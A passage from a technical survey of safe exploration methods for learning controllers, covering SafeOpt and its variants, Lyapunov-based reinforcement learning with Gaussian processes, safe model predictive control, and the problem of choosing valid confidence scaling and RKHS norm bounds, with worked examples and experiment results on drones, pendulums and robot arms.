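$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})},$$

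with σ² as the noise variance in the GP model.

The safety half of the guarantee follows by induction. The seeds are safe, and if $x$ is in the safe set and the confidence band contains $f$, then $f(x')\ge f(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge \ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$ for every setting $x'$ that $x$ certifies as safe.

The second half concerns a stretch of trials during which the safe set does not grow. Both groups of candidates can then only shrink, and the information gain controls how fast the widest interval among them narrows. When that interval is narrower than ε, the lower bound at every expander is within ε of the true score. By then, the algorithm must have certified any setting that one more reachability step would add. So either the safe set grows or the algorithm has already certified everything in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$ arises because each growth adds at least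 one setting.

This worst case, in which the safe set grows one setting at a time, makes $t^*$ very large. With 1,000 reachable settings, ε = 0.1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, γ = 20, and the newer, much smaller scaling factor of 9.2 from the previous section, the condition requires about 300 million trials, even if β and γ stay fixed. The theorem establishes that the search eventually succeeds, but its bound is too large to use for planning an experiment.

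Some of SafeOpt's inefficiency comes from the algorithm itself, which tries to expand the safe set wherever it can, including in directions where no good setting is likely. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) reports that this hurts performance more in two dimensions than in one, because a two-dimensional safe set has a longer boundary with more irrelevant points on it. StageOpt, a later algorithm in the same family, expands the safe set first and then optimises within it.

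### The original experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which picks the setting with the highest upper confidence bound regardless of safety, and with Safe-UCB, which does the same but only among settings certified as safe.

The first test used functions that fit the assumptions by construction. The researchers drew 100 random functions from a GP on a 50 × 50 grid and ran SafeOpt and Safe-UCB on each function from 100 random safe seeds, for 100 rounds per run. They estimated *L* from the slopes of other random draws. Both safe algorithms were very unlikely to try a point below the threshold, whereas GP-UCB did so repeatedly. SafeOpt found better points than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because its selection rule did not favor low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, even when trying them would have made better settings available.

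The second test used a public set of film ratings, with 943 users and 1,682 films, and counted a recommendation as unsafe if the user's rating was below the overall mean. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe, while GP-UCB's fourth was unsafe. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations very rarely.

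The third test used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries whose spinal cords were stimulated by electrodes. The task was to find the electrode positions, described by four numbers, that produced the strongest response. Poor positions are often painful. GP-UCB quickly violated the safety threshold, while both safe algorithms explored a large part of the reachable set without doing so. The kernel came from 351 recorded stimulations covering 126 configurations, so the algorithms started with considerable knowledge that might not be available for a new patient. Both of these applications replayed existing data, so neither put a person or an animal at risk.

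### Thirty flights with a drone

The drone with two gains was the first real robot to run SafeOpt. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 whose onboard controller was proprietary, so they could not calculate good gains from a model. An overhead camera system tracked the flights. The score penalised control effort and errors in position, velocity, pitch and rotation, and the threshold excluded controllers that did much worse than the starting one.

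The search took 30 flights. The first three tested gains very close to the starting pair, to establish where the safe region lay. The next flights tested gains that were further apart and expanded the region. The last ones clustered around the best gains. None of the 30 flights scored below the threshold, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its target, whereas the initial controller had been sluggish. The experiment is good evidence that the method is practical. It is weak evidence about the failure rate, because the theorem's $1-\delta$ refers to whole learning runs and this was only one run.

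SafeOpt's guarantee only keeps the measured score above the threshold, so the drone can still crash if the score doesn't capture what makes a controller unsafe. This happened in a later experiment by the same group. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a more sophisticated controller with two parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio. They based the score on the drone's average distance from its target position and used it as the safety constraint too. The certified region came to include time constants as low as 0.3, compared with 0.9 at the start. Controllers with such low time constants track the target aggressively and score well, but they also amplify sensor noise. The drone crashed badly, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

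They addressed this with SafeOpt-MC, an extension that has a separate GP for each safety constraint and certifies a setting only if it passes all of them. They added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity, and the algorithm then stopped expanding the set of safe settings before it violated either constraint. In another test, the drone flew a circle with a one-metre radius. The algorithm used the results at 1 metre per second to certify settings at slightly higher speeds, and gradually raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second without violating the limits.

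### Why the drone version has no Lipschitz constant

In the drone experiments, a setting was safe if the lower end of the GP's own band was above the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped *L* because it is one more number to guess. If it is too large, the safe set hardly grows, and if it is too small, the algorithm certifies unsafe settings as safe. The kernel already describes how fast the function can change, and they found the kernel easier to specify than *L*.

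The kernel and the norm bound *B* imply a Lipschitz constant. For the drone's kernel with *B* = 2 and $k(x,x)=1$, this constant is $\sqrt3\,B/0.05$, or about 69 per unit of gain. In the noise-free example from the previous section, where one flight scored 1.5, it certifies gains within 0.022 of the flown pair. The GP's band certifies gains within 0.024, so the separate constant adds nothing there. An engineer who guessed *L* = 20 would certify gains up to 0.075 away, where a function that satisfies the norm bound can be as low as −0.87.

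The safety half of the theorem still holds after this change, since it only requires the band to contain the truth. Exploration is harder because, without *L*, there is no simple formula for which settings could expand the safe set. The modified algorithm instead recomputes the GP as if a trial at $x$ had returned its upper bound, and counts how many new settings would pass. To save time, it checks candidates in order of decreasing uncertainty and stops at the first that would expand the set. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that it is difficult to prove that this version explores the whole reachable set. Sui and colleagues have a theorem for a compromise that accepts either certificate, but its formula for $t^*$ uses the number of all settings on the list instead of the number of reachable settings.

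### Why it works only for a few parameters

SafeOpt computes an interval for every setting on its list. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters make 10,000 settings, four make 100 million and six make a trillion.

A coarser grid would not solve the problem, because the safe set grows from one setting to its neighbours. On the drone's grid, neighbouring gains were about 0.007 apart, so a certificate that reaches 0.024 covers three steps along each axis. With only 20 values per gain, the spacing would be 0.037, so the first flight would certify no other pair and the search would never leave the starting point.

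Berkenkamp and colleagues also note that it is hard to choose a suitable kernel when there are many parameters. Several later methods avoid the grid. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) lists a variant that searches with a swarm of moving candidate points, starting from settings already known to be safe. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* chooses the most informative safe setting directly from the GP, without a grid or a Lipschitz constant. These methods remove the computational obstacle, but they still need a suitable kernel.

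### Crossing an unsafe gap with a backup controller

SafeOpt assumes that a trial cannot be interrupted. On a robot, however, a computer can monitor the motion and take over before anything breaks. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to reach safe regions that lie beyond unsafe settings. The algorithm first learns which controllers are safe from which states. It then tries uncertified settings from anywhere on the list, and switches to a safe backup controller if the robot reaches the border of the states known to be recoverable. If a trial finishes without a switch, its setting is safe and becomes the seed of a new region. On a Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on a rotating arm, GoSafe found a second region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. In two runs, a standard method that tolerates failures found a similar controller, once in 28 trials with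 10 failures and once in 18 trials with 7. GoSafe needed far more trials, including 100 just to learn about the states.

That stage becomes impractical beyond about three state dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) replaces it by recording the states the robot passes through during safe trials. A controller that completes a trial safely is also a valid backup for every state in that trial, so the algorithm lets a risky trial continue only while the robot is close enough to a recorded state. In a simulated reaching task with a seven-joint robot arm, over 20 runs of 200 trials, it found a separate safe region that SafeOpt missed, and 99.9% of its trials were safe. The few failures occurred during the ordinary SafeOpt steps, not the risky global search. On the real arm, three runs of 50 trials had no failures and produced a better controller than the swarm variant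 of SafeOpt.

Both algorithms keep a high-probability safety guarantee but need more assumptions. The constraint must apply to each state separately, such as a distance to a wall, because a backup controller cannot reduce a total that has already accumulated. For GoSafeOpt, the engineer must also know how far the robot can move between two sensor readings. Neither method finds every safe region. If the best controller is safe but takes the robot through states with no known backup, the algorithm interrupts the trial each time and never identifies the controller as safe.

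## Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning with a Gaussian process model

SafeOpt judges a whole trial by one number. In their 2017 work on reinforcement learning, where every state along the way must be safe, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead use the GP to model the dynamics. They write the next state as

$$x_{t+1}=h(x_t,u_t)+g(x_t,u_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action, $h$ an approximate model that an engineer already has, and $g$ its unknown error. The GP learns $g$ from observed transitions.

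The system must stay inside a region of attraction, from which the current policy always returns it to its goal. This region depends on the policy as well as the physics. One controller may recover a pendulum from a tilt where another would let it fall, so changing the policy can make a safe state unsafe. The learner can also collect data only in states from which its current policy can recover. The method therefore alternates between exploring inside the certified region and using the improved model to find a policy with a larger certified region.

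### The Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function makes it possible to prove that a region is safe by checking a single step from each state, instead of following every trajectory forever. It assigns each state a number $v(x)$ that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. The level set $V(c)$ contains all states with $v(x)\le c$. If the policy lowers $v$ in one step from every state in $V(c)$ except the goal, the system never leaves the set and eventually reaches the goal.

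The theory assumes that $v$ is given. Energy is a good candidate for mechanical systems. In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the total future cost under the policy, which falls at each step if every state other than the goal has a positive cost. The choice of $v$ matters because the method can certify only level sets of $v$. If $v$ rises briefly while the system recovers from a state, that state fails the test.

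### Checking a continuous region on a grid

The GP gives a band for the next state, not its exact value. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, the highest value that $v$ can take after one step is

$$u_n(x)=v(\mu(x))+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x),$$

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of the next state under the policy. (As in SafeOpt, the algorithm keeps only the part of each interval that agrees with all earlier ones.)

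A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, it demands a larger decrease at the grid points:

$$u_n(x)<v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau,\qquad L_{\Delta v}=L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v.$$

Here $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Moving a distance $\tau$ away from a grid point changes the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so state and action together change by at most $(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The next state changes by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, and its value of $v$ by at most $L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The last $L_v$ in the formula accounts for the change in $v$ at the current state.

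A system with one state coordinate and $v(x)=|x|$ illustrates the condition, although the theory requires a differentiable $v$ and $|x|$ is not differentiable at zero. Here $L_v=1$. If $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are also 1, $L_{\Delta v}$ is 3, and a grid with τ = 0.01 needs a margin of 0.03. At the state 0.5, the upper value must therefore be below 0.47. If the model predicts a next state of 0.40 with σ = 0.02, then with β = 2 the upper value is 0.44, and the state passes. With β = 9.2, the value from the earlier confidence bound example, the upper value is about 0.58, and the state fails. Because 0.58 is greater than 0.5, this bound does not even rule out the policy moving the system away from its goal. To pass with β = 9.2, σ must fall below 0.0076, which takes roughly seven times as many measurements if σ shrinks with the square root of their number.

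Very close to the goal, states cannot pass the test however much data the learner has. At the state 0.02, for example, the test would require the next value of $v$ to be below −0.01, which is impossible. The learner therefore treats the small region that its starting policy already stabilises as passing by assumption.

Theorem 2 of the paper shows that $V(c)$ is a region of attraction with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every grid point in it passes. Theorem 3 extends this to the whole learning process, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every region the learner certifies lies inside the true region of attraction of the policy in use at the time.

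### Choosing what to try

An exploratory action may increase $v$ as long as it leaves the system inside the certified region, from which the current policy can bring it back. The algorithm therefore allows an action at a state in $V(c)$ if the upper value of $v$ after that action is at most $c$.

Suppose the certified region is $|x|\le 0.8$. At 0.5, the learner considers an action with a predicted next state of 0.6 and σ = 0.05. With β = 2 the upper value is 0.70, so the learner may try the action even though it moves the system away from the goal. With β = 9.2 the upper value is 1.06, which is outside the region, so the action is not allowed.

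Among the allowed state-action pairs, the algorithm picks the one with the widest interval for $v$ at the next state. It updates the GP with the result, then looks for the policy that gives the largest $c$. Because the condition for allowed pairs separates exploration from the policy, the learner can test actions its policy would never choose, and so find out whether a different policy would recover from more states.

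### Safety and exploration need different assumptions

| Assumption | Safety (Theorems 2 and 3) | Exploration (Theorem 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Known Lipschitz constants | Yes | Yes |
| A Lyapunov function and a safe initial policy | Yes | Yes |
| A band with uniform coverage | Yes, from any model | Yes, from a GP |
| Model error with RKHS norm at most *B* | No | Yes |
| A finite set of exploratory actions | No | Yes |
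| Access to every state in the certified region | No | Yes |

The safety proof uses only the band and the Lipschitz constants, so later work could use other kinds of model. But replacing the GP with neural networks requires justifying the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics as well as the uniform coverage. This is easy to overlook because, with a GP, the kernel and *B* supply both for $g$.

Theorem 4 compares the learner with an oracle that starts from the same safe set and knows the value of $v$ after each safe action to within ε. After a finite number of measurements, the learner has certified at least every state-action pair that the oracle could. The required number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's $t^*$, with reachable state-action pairs in place of settings and an extra factor for the number of state coordinates, so it is just as unsuitable for planning an experiment.

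### The pendulum experiment

The idealised algorithm is intractable because it searches all policies with a limited Lipschitz constant for the one with the largest region. The practical version uses gradient descent to lower the policy's expected cost, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition. It then computes the new policy's region and can return to the old policy if the region has shrunk. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that this version keeps the safety guarantee but gives up the exploration guarantee.

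The test task was to balance a simulated pendulum upright with a motor. The motor's torque was limited, so the pendulum would fall once it tilted past a certain angle. The prior model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. The starting policy was the best one for that model, but it pushed too weakly, performed poorly and had only a small region of attraction. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and a GP with a combination of linear and Matérn kernels modelled the dynamics.

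After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and control had improved greatly. The pendulum never fell during learning. Because this was a simulation, the researchers could also confirm that the certified region lay inside the true one.

However, they did not use the β from their theorem. They considered the theoretical intervals conservative and fixed β = 2 to learn from less data. They state that the decrease condition then holds with high probability for each state, but not jointly over the state space. If the error is Gaussian, the true value at any one state has about a 2.3% chance of lying above the upper end of the interval. The Lyapunov argument needs the condition to hold jointly for all states in the region. If $v$ rises at a state near the edge, the system can leave the region, and if it rises further inside, the system may circle without reaching the goal. The danger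 is greatest at states that barely satisfy the condition, because the others can tolerate a larger error.

The algorithm's joint safety guarantee did not apply to this run. The absence of falls is still encouraging evidence for the method on a problem with two state coordinates.

### The grid and access to states

The theorem measures distance as the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, so a regular grid in $d$ dimensions needs a spacing of $2\tau/d$. If each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.01, the grid has $(100d)^d$ points. The times below are for computing one variance per grid point with 50 data points (about 2,500 operations per variance) on a processor that sustains $10^{12}$ operations per second.

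| State coordinates | Grid points | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 3 | 27 million | 0.07 seconds |
| 4 | 26 billion | about a minute |
| 6 | $4.7\times10^{16}$ | almost four years |

The policy network can require an even finer grid, because Berkenkamp and colleagues use a conservative estimate of its Lipschitz constant. If that estimate is 10 instead of 1, $L_{\Delta v}$ rises from 3 to 12 in the example above, and the same margin requires a grid four times as fine along each axis, with 16 times as many points in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in six. The penalty in the training objective helps by discouraging policies with large Lipschitz constants. The check also need not run in real time, because a certified policy remains safe to use indefinitely. For higher dimensions, they suggest a grid that adapts its resolution, but they did not test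 it.

The exploration theorem assumes that the learner can take a measurement at any state it chooses within the certified region. But to measure a pendulum at a particular angle and speed, a controller must first bring it there, and it may be unable to reach some combinations. The theorem also assumes that the motion is deterministic, with noise only in the measurements, so it does not cover disturbances such as a gust of wind that moves the system.

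### Planning a way back

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) avoids the grid by checking only the trajectory the system is about to follow. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again from the new state. SafeMPC requires a known safe region and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. Every plan must end in the safe region, even in the worst case that the GP's band allows.

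To find that worst case, SafeMPC encloses the possible states after each step in an ellipsoid:

1. It passes the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the prior model and shifts the result by the GP's predicted mean.
2. It adds β standard deviations of model uncertainty, plus Lipschitz bounds on how far the approximation can be off between the centre of the ellipsoid and its edge.
3. It encloses the sum in a new ellipsoid and repeats the calculation for the next step.

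In one dimension, the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose the prior model carries the interval's width over unchanged, the unknown part $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, and βσ is 0.04 throughout, with β = 2. The half-width $r$ then follows $r_{t+1}=1.2\,r_t+0.04$ and grows from 0.04 after one step to 0.30 after five. With β = 9.2, it would be 1.37 after five steps. In practice, SafeMPC plans with feedback, so later actions respond to deviations from the plan. If the feedback halves each deviation under the prior model, the half-width after five steps is about 0.12 with β = 2.

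When the planner finds no new plan that ends in the safe region, the system carries out the rest of the previous plan and then hands over to the backup controller. Because the previous plan was safe in the worst case, the system can always return to the safe region, which gives a joint guarantee for the entire operation.

The researchers tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum, again with β fixed at 2. In the first experiment, they reset the pendulum to a chosen state before every measurement. With a planning horizon of one step, the learner could go only one step outside the safe region and soon stopped gaining much information. Four steps worked best. With five, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was too large for effective exploration early on. In the second experiment, they let the pendulum run for 200 steps without resets. Four steps was again the best horizon, so the method does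 not depend on the access to arbitrary states that Theorem 4 assumed.

SafeMPC does depend on the safe region it starts from. In the pendulum experiments, the researchers derived this region from an inner approximation of the true region of attraction, which they could work out because they had written the simulation. They acknowledge that such a region is difficult to find for general systems, and suggest methods that learn regions of attraction as a possible source. The Lyapunov method could thus supply SafeMPC's starting region.

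An extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), relaxes the requirements on the model. Since each plan involves only a few predictions, the band must contain the truth only at a finite number of inputs per time step, jointly over all steps. Any statistical model with this property works, such as a GP under the RKHS assumption. The backup controller may also let the system leave the safe region without ever violating the constraints.

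This version plans for performance as well as safety. A racing driver needs to look far ahead to take a corner well, but only a short way ahead to be sure of being able to brake. SafeMPC therefore plans a long performance trajectory and a short safety trajectory that share at least their first action. Koller and colleagues show how the more obvious design, which lets a learner pick any action and replaces unsafe ones with the nearest safe action, can fail. For example, a system at position 0 can move one place left, stay, or move one place right. Moving left is unsafe but has the lowest cost, and moving right is safe and has the next lowest. The learner picks left every time, and each time its choice is replaced with staying put, the nearest safe action, so the system never moves.

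For speed, they limited the GP to 150 data points, chosen for how informative their inputs were. The confidence theorem does not strictly cover this selection, because whether an early point is kept depends on where later points lie, and those locations depend on the noise in the early measurement.

### Later work on predictive control

Ellipsoids are easy to compute with, but they can be much larger than the set of states the system could reach. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Zeilinger, 2025) describes existing GP-based predictive controllers as either approximate, and so without guarantees, or overly conservative. It proposes drawing a finite number of possible dynamics functions from the GP and building the reachable set from their trajectories. The paper proves how many draws are enough for safety and stability with high probability,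 and demonstrates the method on two numerical examples.

*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) focuses on speed. Its method tracks the size of the uncertainty with one extra number that changes along the plan, and updates the GP during operation. According to the paper, no earlier computationally efficient method could learn the dynamics online and still ensure safety.

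*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) combines Lyapunov functions with convex optimisation, which is comparatively fast. An earlier method for guaranteed safe exploration required exact knowledge of the dynamics, but the new method needs only a linear approximation that some controller can stabilise, and a GP learns the rest online. The evidence for it so far comes from simulations.

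### How far safe exploration can go

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (February 2026) ask how large a safe region exploration can reach. Their model assigns each state-action pair a set of possible next states and assumes that the set always contains the true one. The algorithm finds the largest zone that is safe for every possibility, collects data throughout it, and uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out possibilities elsewhere. It repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the model changes, a point they call the equilibrium. They also prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside, so some continuity assumption is necessary.

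Theorem 4 had already compared a learner with the best that safe exploration could achieve, but only for a given Lyapunov function. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe their answer as the first. Their newer method needs no Lyapunov function, so its zone can have any shape.

In three simulated tasks, the method never violated a constraint. The final zone covered 100% of the largest possible one for a double integrator (a point mass that the controller pushes back and forth), about 96% for a unicycle and 52% for a pendulum. Coverage depends heavily on the assumed Lipschitz constant. For the double integrator, whose true constant is 1.73, a guess of 1.90 still gave 100%, but 2.00 gave about 1%. Part of this drop probably comes from the task's integer grid, because a guess of 2 is the smallest that allows neighbouring states to have next states two units apart. For the pendulum, raising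 the constant from 3 to 4 cut coverage from 52% to about 9%.

The algorithm still relies on the older idealisations that the learner can start from any state and that one visit reveals the next state without noise. It also works on a grid, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, which is already 6,355 for the double integrator.

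## SafeOpt in practice: guessed constants and lost guarantees

SafeOpt's theorem applies only if the scaling factor β comes from a proven formula. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula with a guess. The drone experiment used β = 2, GoSafe used 3 and GoSafeOpt used 4. Sui and colleagues did not report their value, but the description of their experiments suggests that they guessed too.

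*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) gives a likely reason. The original formula has very large constants, and the improved one contains the information gain, which is hard to evaluate.

The theorem does not apply to a guessed β because nobody has proved that a band with a constant β has uniform coverage. The valid formula adds a noise term to the norm bound *B*, so the theorem could justify β = 2 only for a function with a norm below 2. Engineers cannot find a good β by trial and error either, because the safety constraint applies from the first trial and they may lose a drone before they discover that a value is too small.

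### How often β = 2 fails

To measure the consequences, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10. Their first test involved no safe exploration. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each, and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. It failed to do so for an average of 27% of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the band must have nearly always held for some functions and nearly always failed for others. The average is probably inflated because the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered −2 to 2. Far from the data the band is about ±2, so it fails on every data set if the function goes outside that range there.

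The second test ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. It used a safety threshold slightly below the function's mean, so every function had safe and unsafe regions, and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. Fiedler and colleagues compared β = 2 with β from a valid formula, with δ = 0.01 and three values of *B*. In the table, final performance is 0 at the safety threshold and 100 at the function's maximum. The last row is for LoSBO, an algorithm described below.

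| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75 |
| *B* = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76 |
| *B* = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45 |
| *B* = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90 |

With β = 2, about 4% of all runs included an unsafe trial, but on the worst function 29% did. The three rows with a value of *B* use the bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, a version Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt. SafeOpt's theorem still holds for this version as long as *B* is at least as large as the true norm, and with the correct *B* it had no violations.

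With *B* = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was 0.86%, below the 1% that δ allows, but the rate on the worst function was over 13%. The average is misleading because the theorem limits the rate to 1% for every function that meets its assumptions.

### Why nobody can supply *B*

Real-β-SafeOpt removes the guess about β but still needs *B*. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical expressions for the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. For many common kernels, the norm is an integral over the frequencies in the function. In one dimension,

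$$\|f\|_k^2=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int\frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\hat k(\omega)}\,d\omega,$$

where $\hat f$ and $\hat k$ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. Since $\hat k$ is tiny at high frequencies, rapid variation adds enormously to the norm. Consider a long train of ripples under a squared exponential kernel. If the wavelength is equal to the kernel's length-scale, the norm is about 1,600 times as large as for equally high ripples with twice that wavelength. An engineer might know the height of every ripple in a controller's score, misjudge the wavelength by a factor of two, and still be wrong about *B* by a factor of more than a thousand.

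Other expressions for the norm work for any kernel by optimising over finite sets of inputs. They need exact function values, and computing them numerically generally gives only lower bounds on the norm.

Data have the same shortcoming. As *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains, finite data in general yield only an underestimate, because the noise-free GP mean is the function of smallest norm through the measurements. In the drone example, one noise-free flight with a score of 1.5 means that the norm is at least 1.5. If a second flight, with one gain changed by 0.05, scored 2.5, the lower limit would rise to about 2.5 and rule out *B* = 2. But no number of flights can rule out a sharp drop between the tested gains, and with it a much larger norm. Measurements can therefore refute a value of *B* but never confirm one. (The 2026 paper proposes to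 estimate the norm from how the approximation error shrinks as data accumulate.)

Choosing a very large *B* to be safe doesn't work, because the band widens with *B* until no new setting passes the safety test. In the table, setting *B* to twice the correct value raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%. Tokmak and colleagues show an example in which a *B* five times the true norm left the algorithm with no setting to try. It is also unclear how large a *B* would be large enough, because the true norm can change a thousandfold with the wavelength of a ripple.

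Recent work still assumes that the norm, or a bound on it, is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles many kinds of noise but takes the norm as known. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes a known bound for every component of the unknown dynamics.

### Kernel settings fitted to the data

A value of *B* is meaningful only for a particular kernel, and the kernel has its own settings, most importantly the length-scale. The theorem assumes that these settings are fixed and correct. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, practitioners often refit them as results come in, and Fiedler and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for refitted kernels are emerging only slowly.

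The paper reports that Real-β-SafeOpt violated the constraint in 12.57% of all runs when it used a Matérn kernel whose length-scale was four times too long. It also reports 943 violations in 10,000 runs, or 9.43%, for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the average. Both are far above the 1% that δ allows.

The violations are unsurprising because a function's norm depends on the kernel. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5 and one input, quadrupling the length-scale can multiply the norm by up to 8, so a correct *B* of 10 might have to become 80. With squared exponential kernels, the function may fall outside the new kernel's RKHS, in which case no *B* is large enough.

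A length-scale five times too short hurt performance more than the long one did. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions drawn from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference as long as the length-scale was right.

Refitting is especially risky for a safe learner because all its data come from the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be least smooth where they are unsafe, and give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a constant *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999 the state slowly shrinks to zero, and with *a* = 1.0001 it grows exponentially, so a score based on the distance from zero changes abruptly between these values. A kernel fitted to data from the stable side could easily have a length-scale that is too long for the boundary, where a mistake does the most harm.

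### A limit on the slope instead of the norm

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which Fiedler and colleagues propose as a repair, drops *B* from the safety test. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant *L* and a known limit *E* on the size of any measurement error. After measuring a score $y$ at a setting $x$, the algorithm certifies every setting $x'$ for which

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h.$$

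If the measured score at $x$ is $y$, the true score there is at least $y-E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ between $x$ and $x'$. With *L* = 2, *E* = 0.1 and a safety threshold of 0, a measured score of 0.7 therefore certifies every point within 0.3 of $x$ as safe. If both assumptions hold, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

The GP still determines which certified setting to try next, but it no longer affects safety. Engineers can therefore tune β or refit the kernel during the run. In the experiments, LoSBO used β = 2, which is too small for a valid confidence band but encourages exploration. It performed better than Real-β-SafeOpt, which had all the correct constants.

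That comparison gave both algorithms a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function, so it does not test a wrong *L*. Requiring a noise limit is also restrictive, because Gaussian noise has none. LoSBO has no exploration theorem, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores some functions badly, although they did not encounter any. When the true score is at the threshold, noise can also make a safe trial look like a failure. Fiedler and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by setting *E* to twice the actual noise limit.

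Whether the substitution is an improvement depends on where *L* comes from. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Tokmak and colleagues object that *L* and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating *L* is about as hard as estimating the norm. The objection is fair for estimates from data, since the steepest slope seen so far is only a lower limit on *L*, and collecting more data already requires safe trials. But *L* is much easier to reason about. It is measured in points per unit of gain, and halving the wavelength of a ripple doubles it, whereas the norm in the example above grew 1,600-fold.

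The set LoSBO certifies is a union of balls around tested settings, so an algorithm can search each ball directly without a grid. Fiedler and colleagues use this in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB, which did slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension but can handle more parameters. They ran it on test functions with up to ten inputs.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, also rely on a known *L*, for an agent that moves through a finite set of states, such as a rover on a map. Their algorithm replaces the GP with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements within a chosen distance $r$. It needs no norm bound and allows sub-Gaussian noise of known size *R*, but the agent must know where each action leads and must start in a safe state. If $N$ equally weighted measurements lie within the distance $r$,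 the band extends on each side by

$$L\,r+\frac{R}{N}\sqrt{2(1+N)\,\ln\!\big(2|S|\sqrt{1+N}/\delta\big)},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. The first term allows for changes in the function over the distance $r$, and the second for noise. With *L* = 2, $r$ = 0.05, *R* = 0.1, 1,000 states and δ = 0.01, the half-width is about 0.27 after 10 measurements and 0.15 after 100. It can never fall below 0.1, because more data do not reduce the first term.

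With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. Processing each new measurement takes a constant amount of computation, unlike an exact GP update. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a GP-based method and had no safety violations.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other methods keep the norm bound but estimate it from data. Since data alone give only a lower limit on the norm, these methods add an assumption about which functions are likely.

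Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, start with a neural network that predicts the norm from the norm of the GP mean and the density of the measurements. To check the prediction, the computer draws $q$ random functions that fit the measurements up to noise. It knows the norm of each one because it built them from weighted copies of the kernel. The estimate *B* must be at least their average norm plus a margin of

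$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

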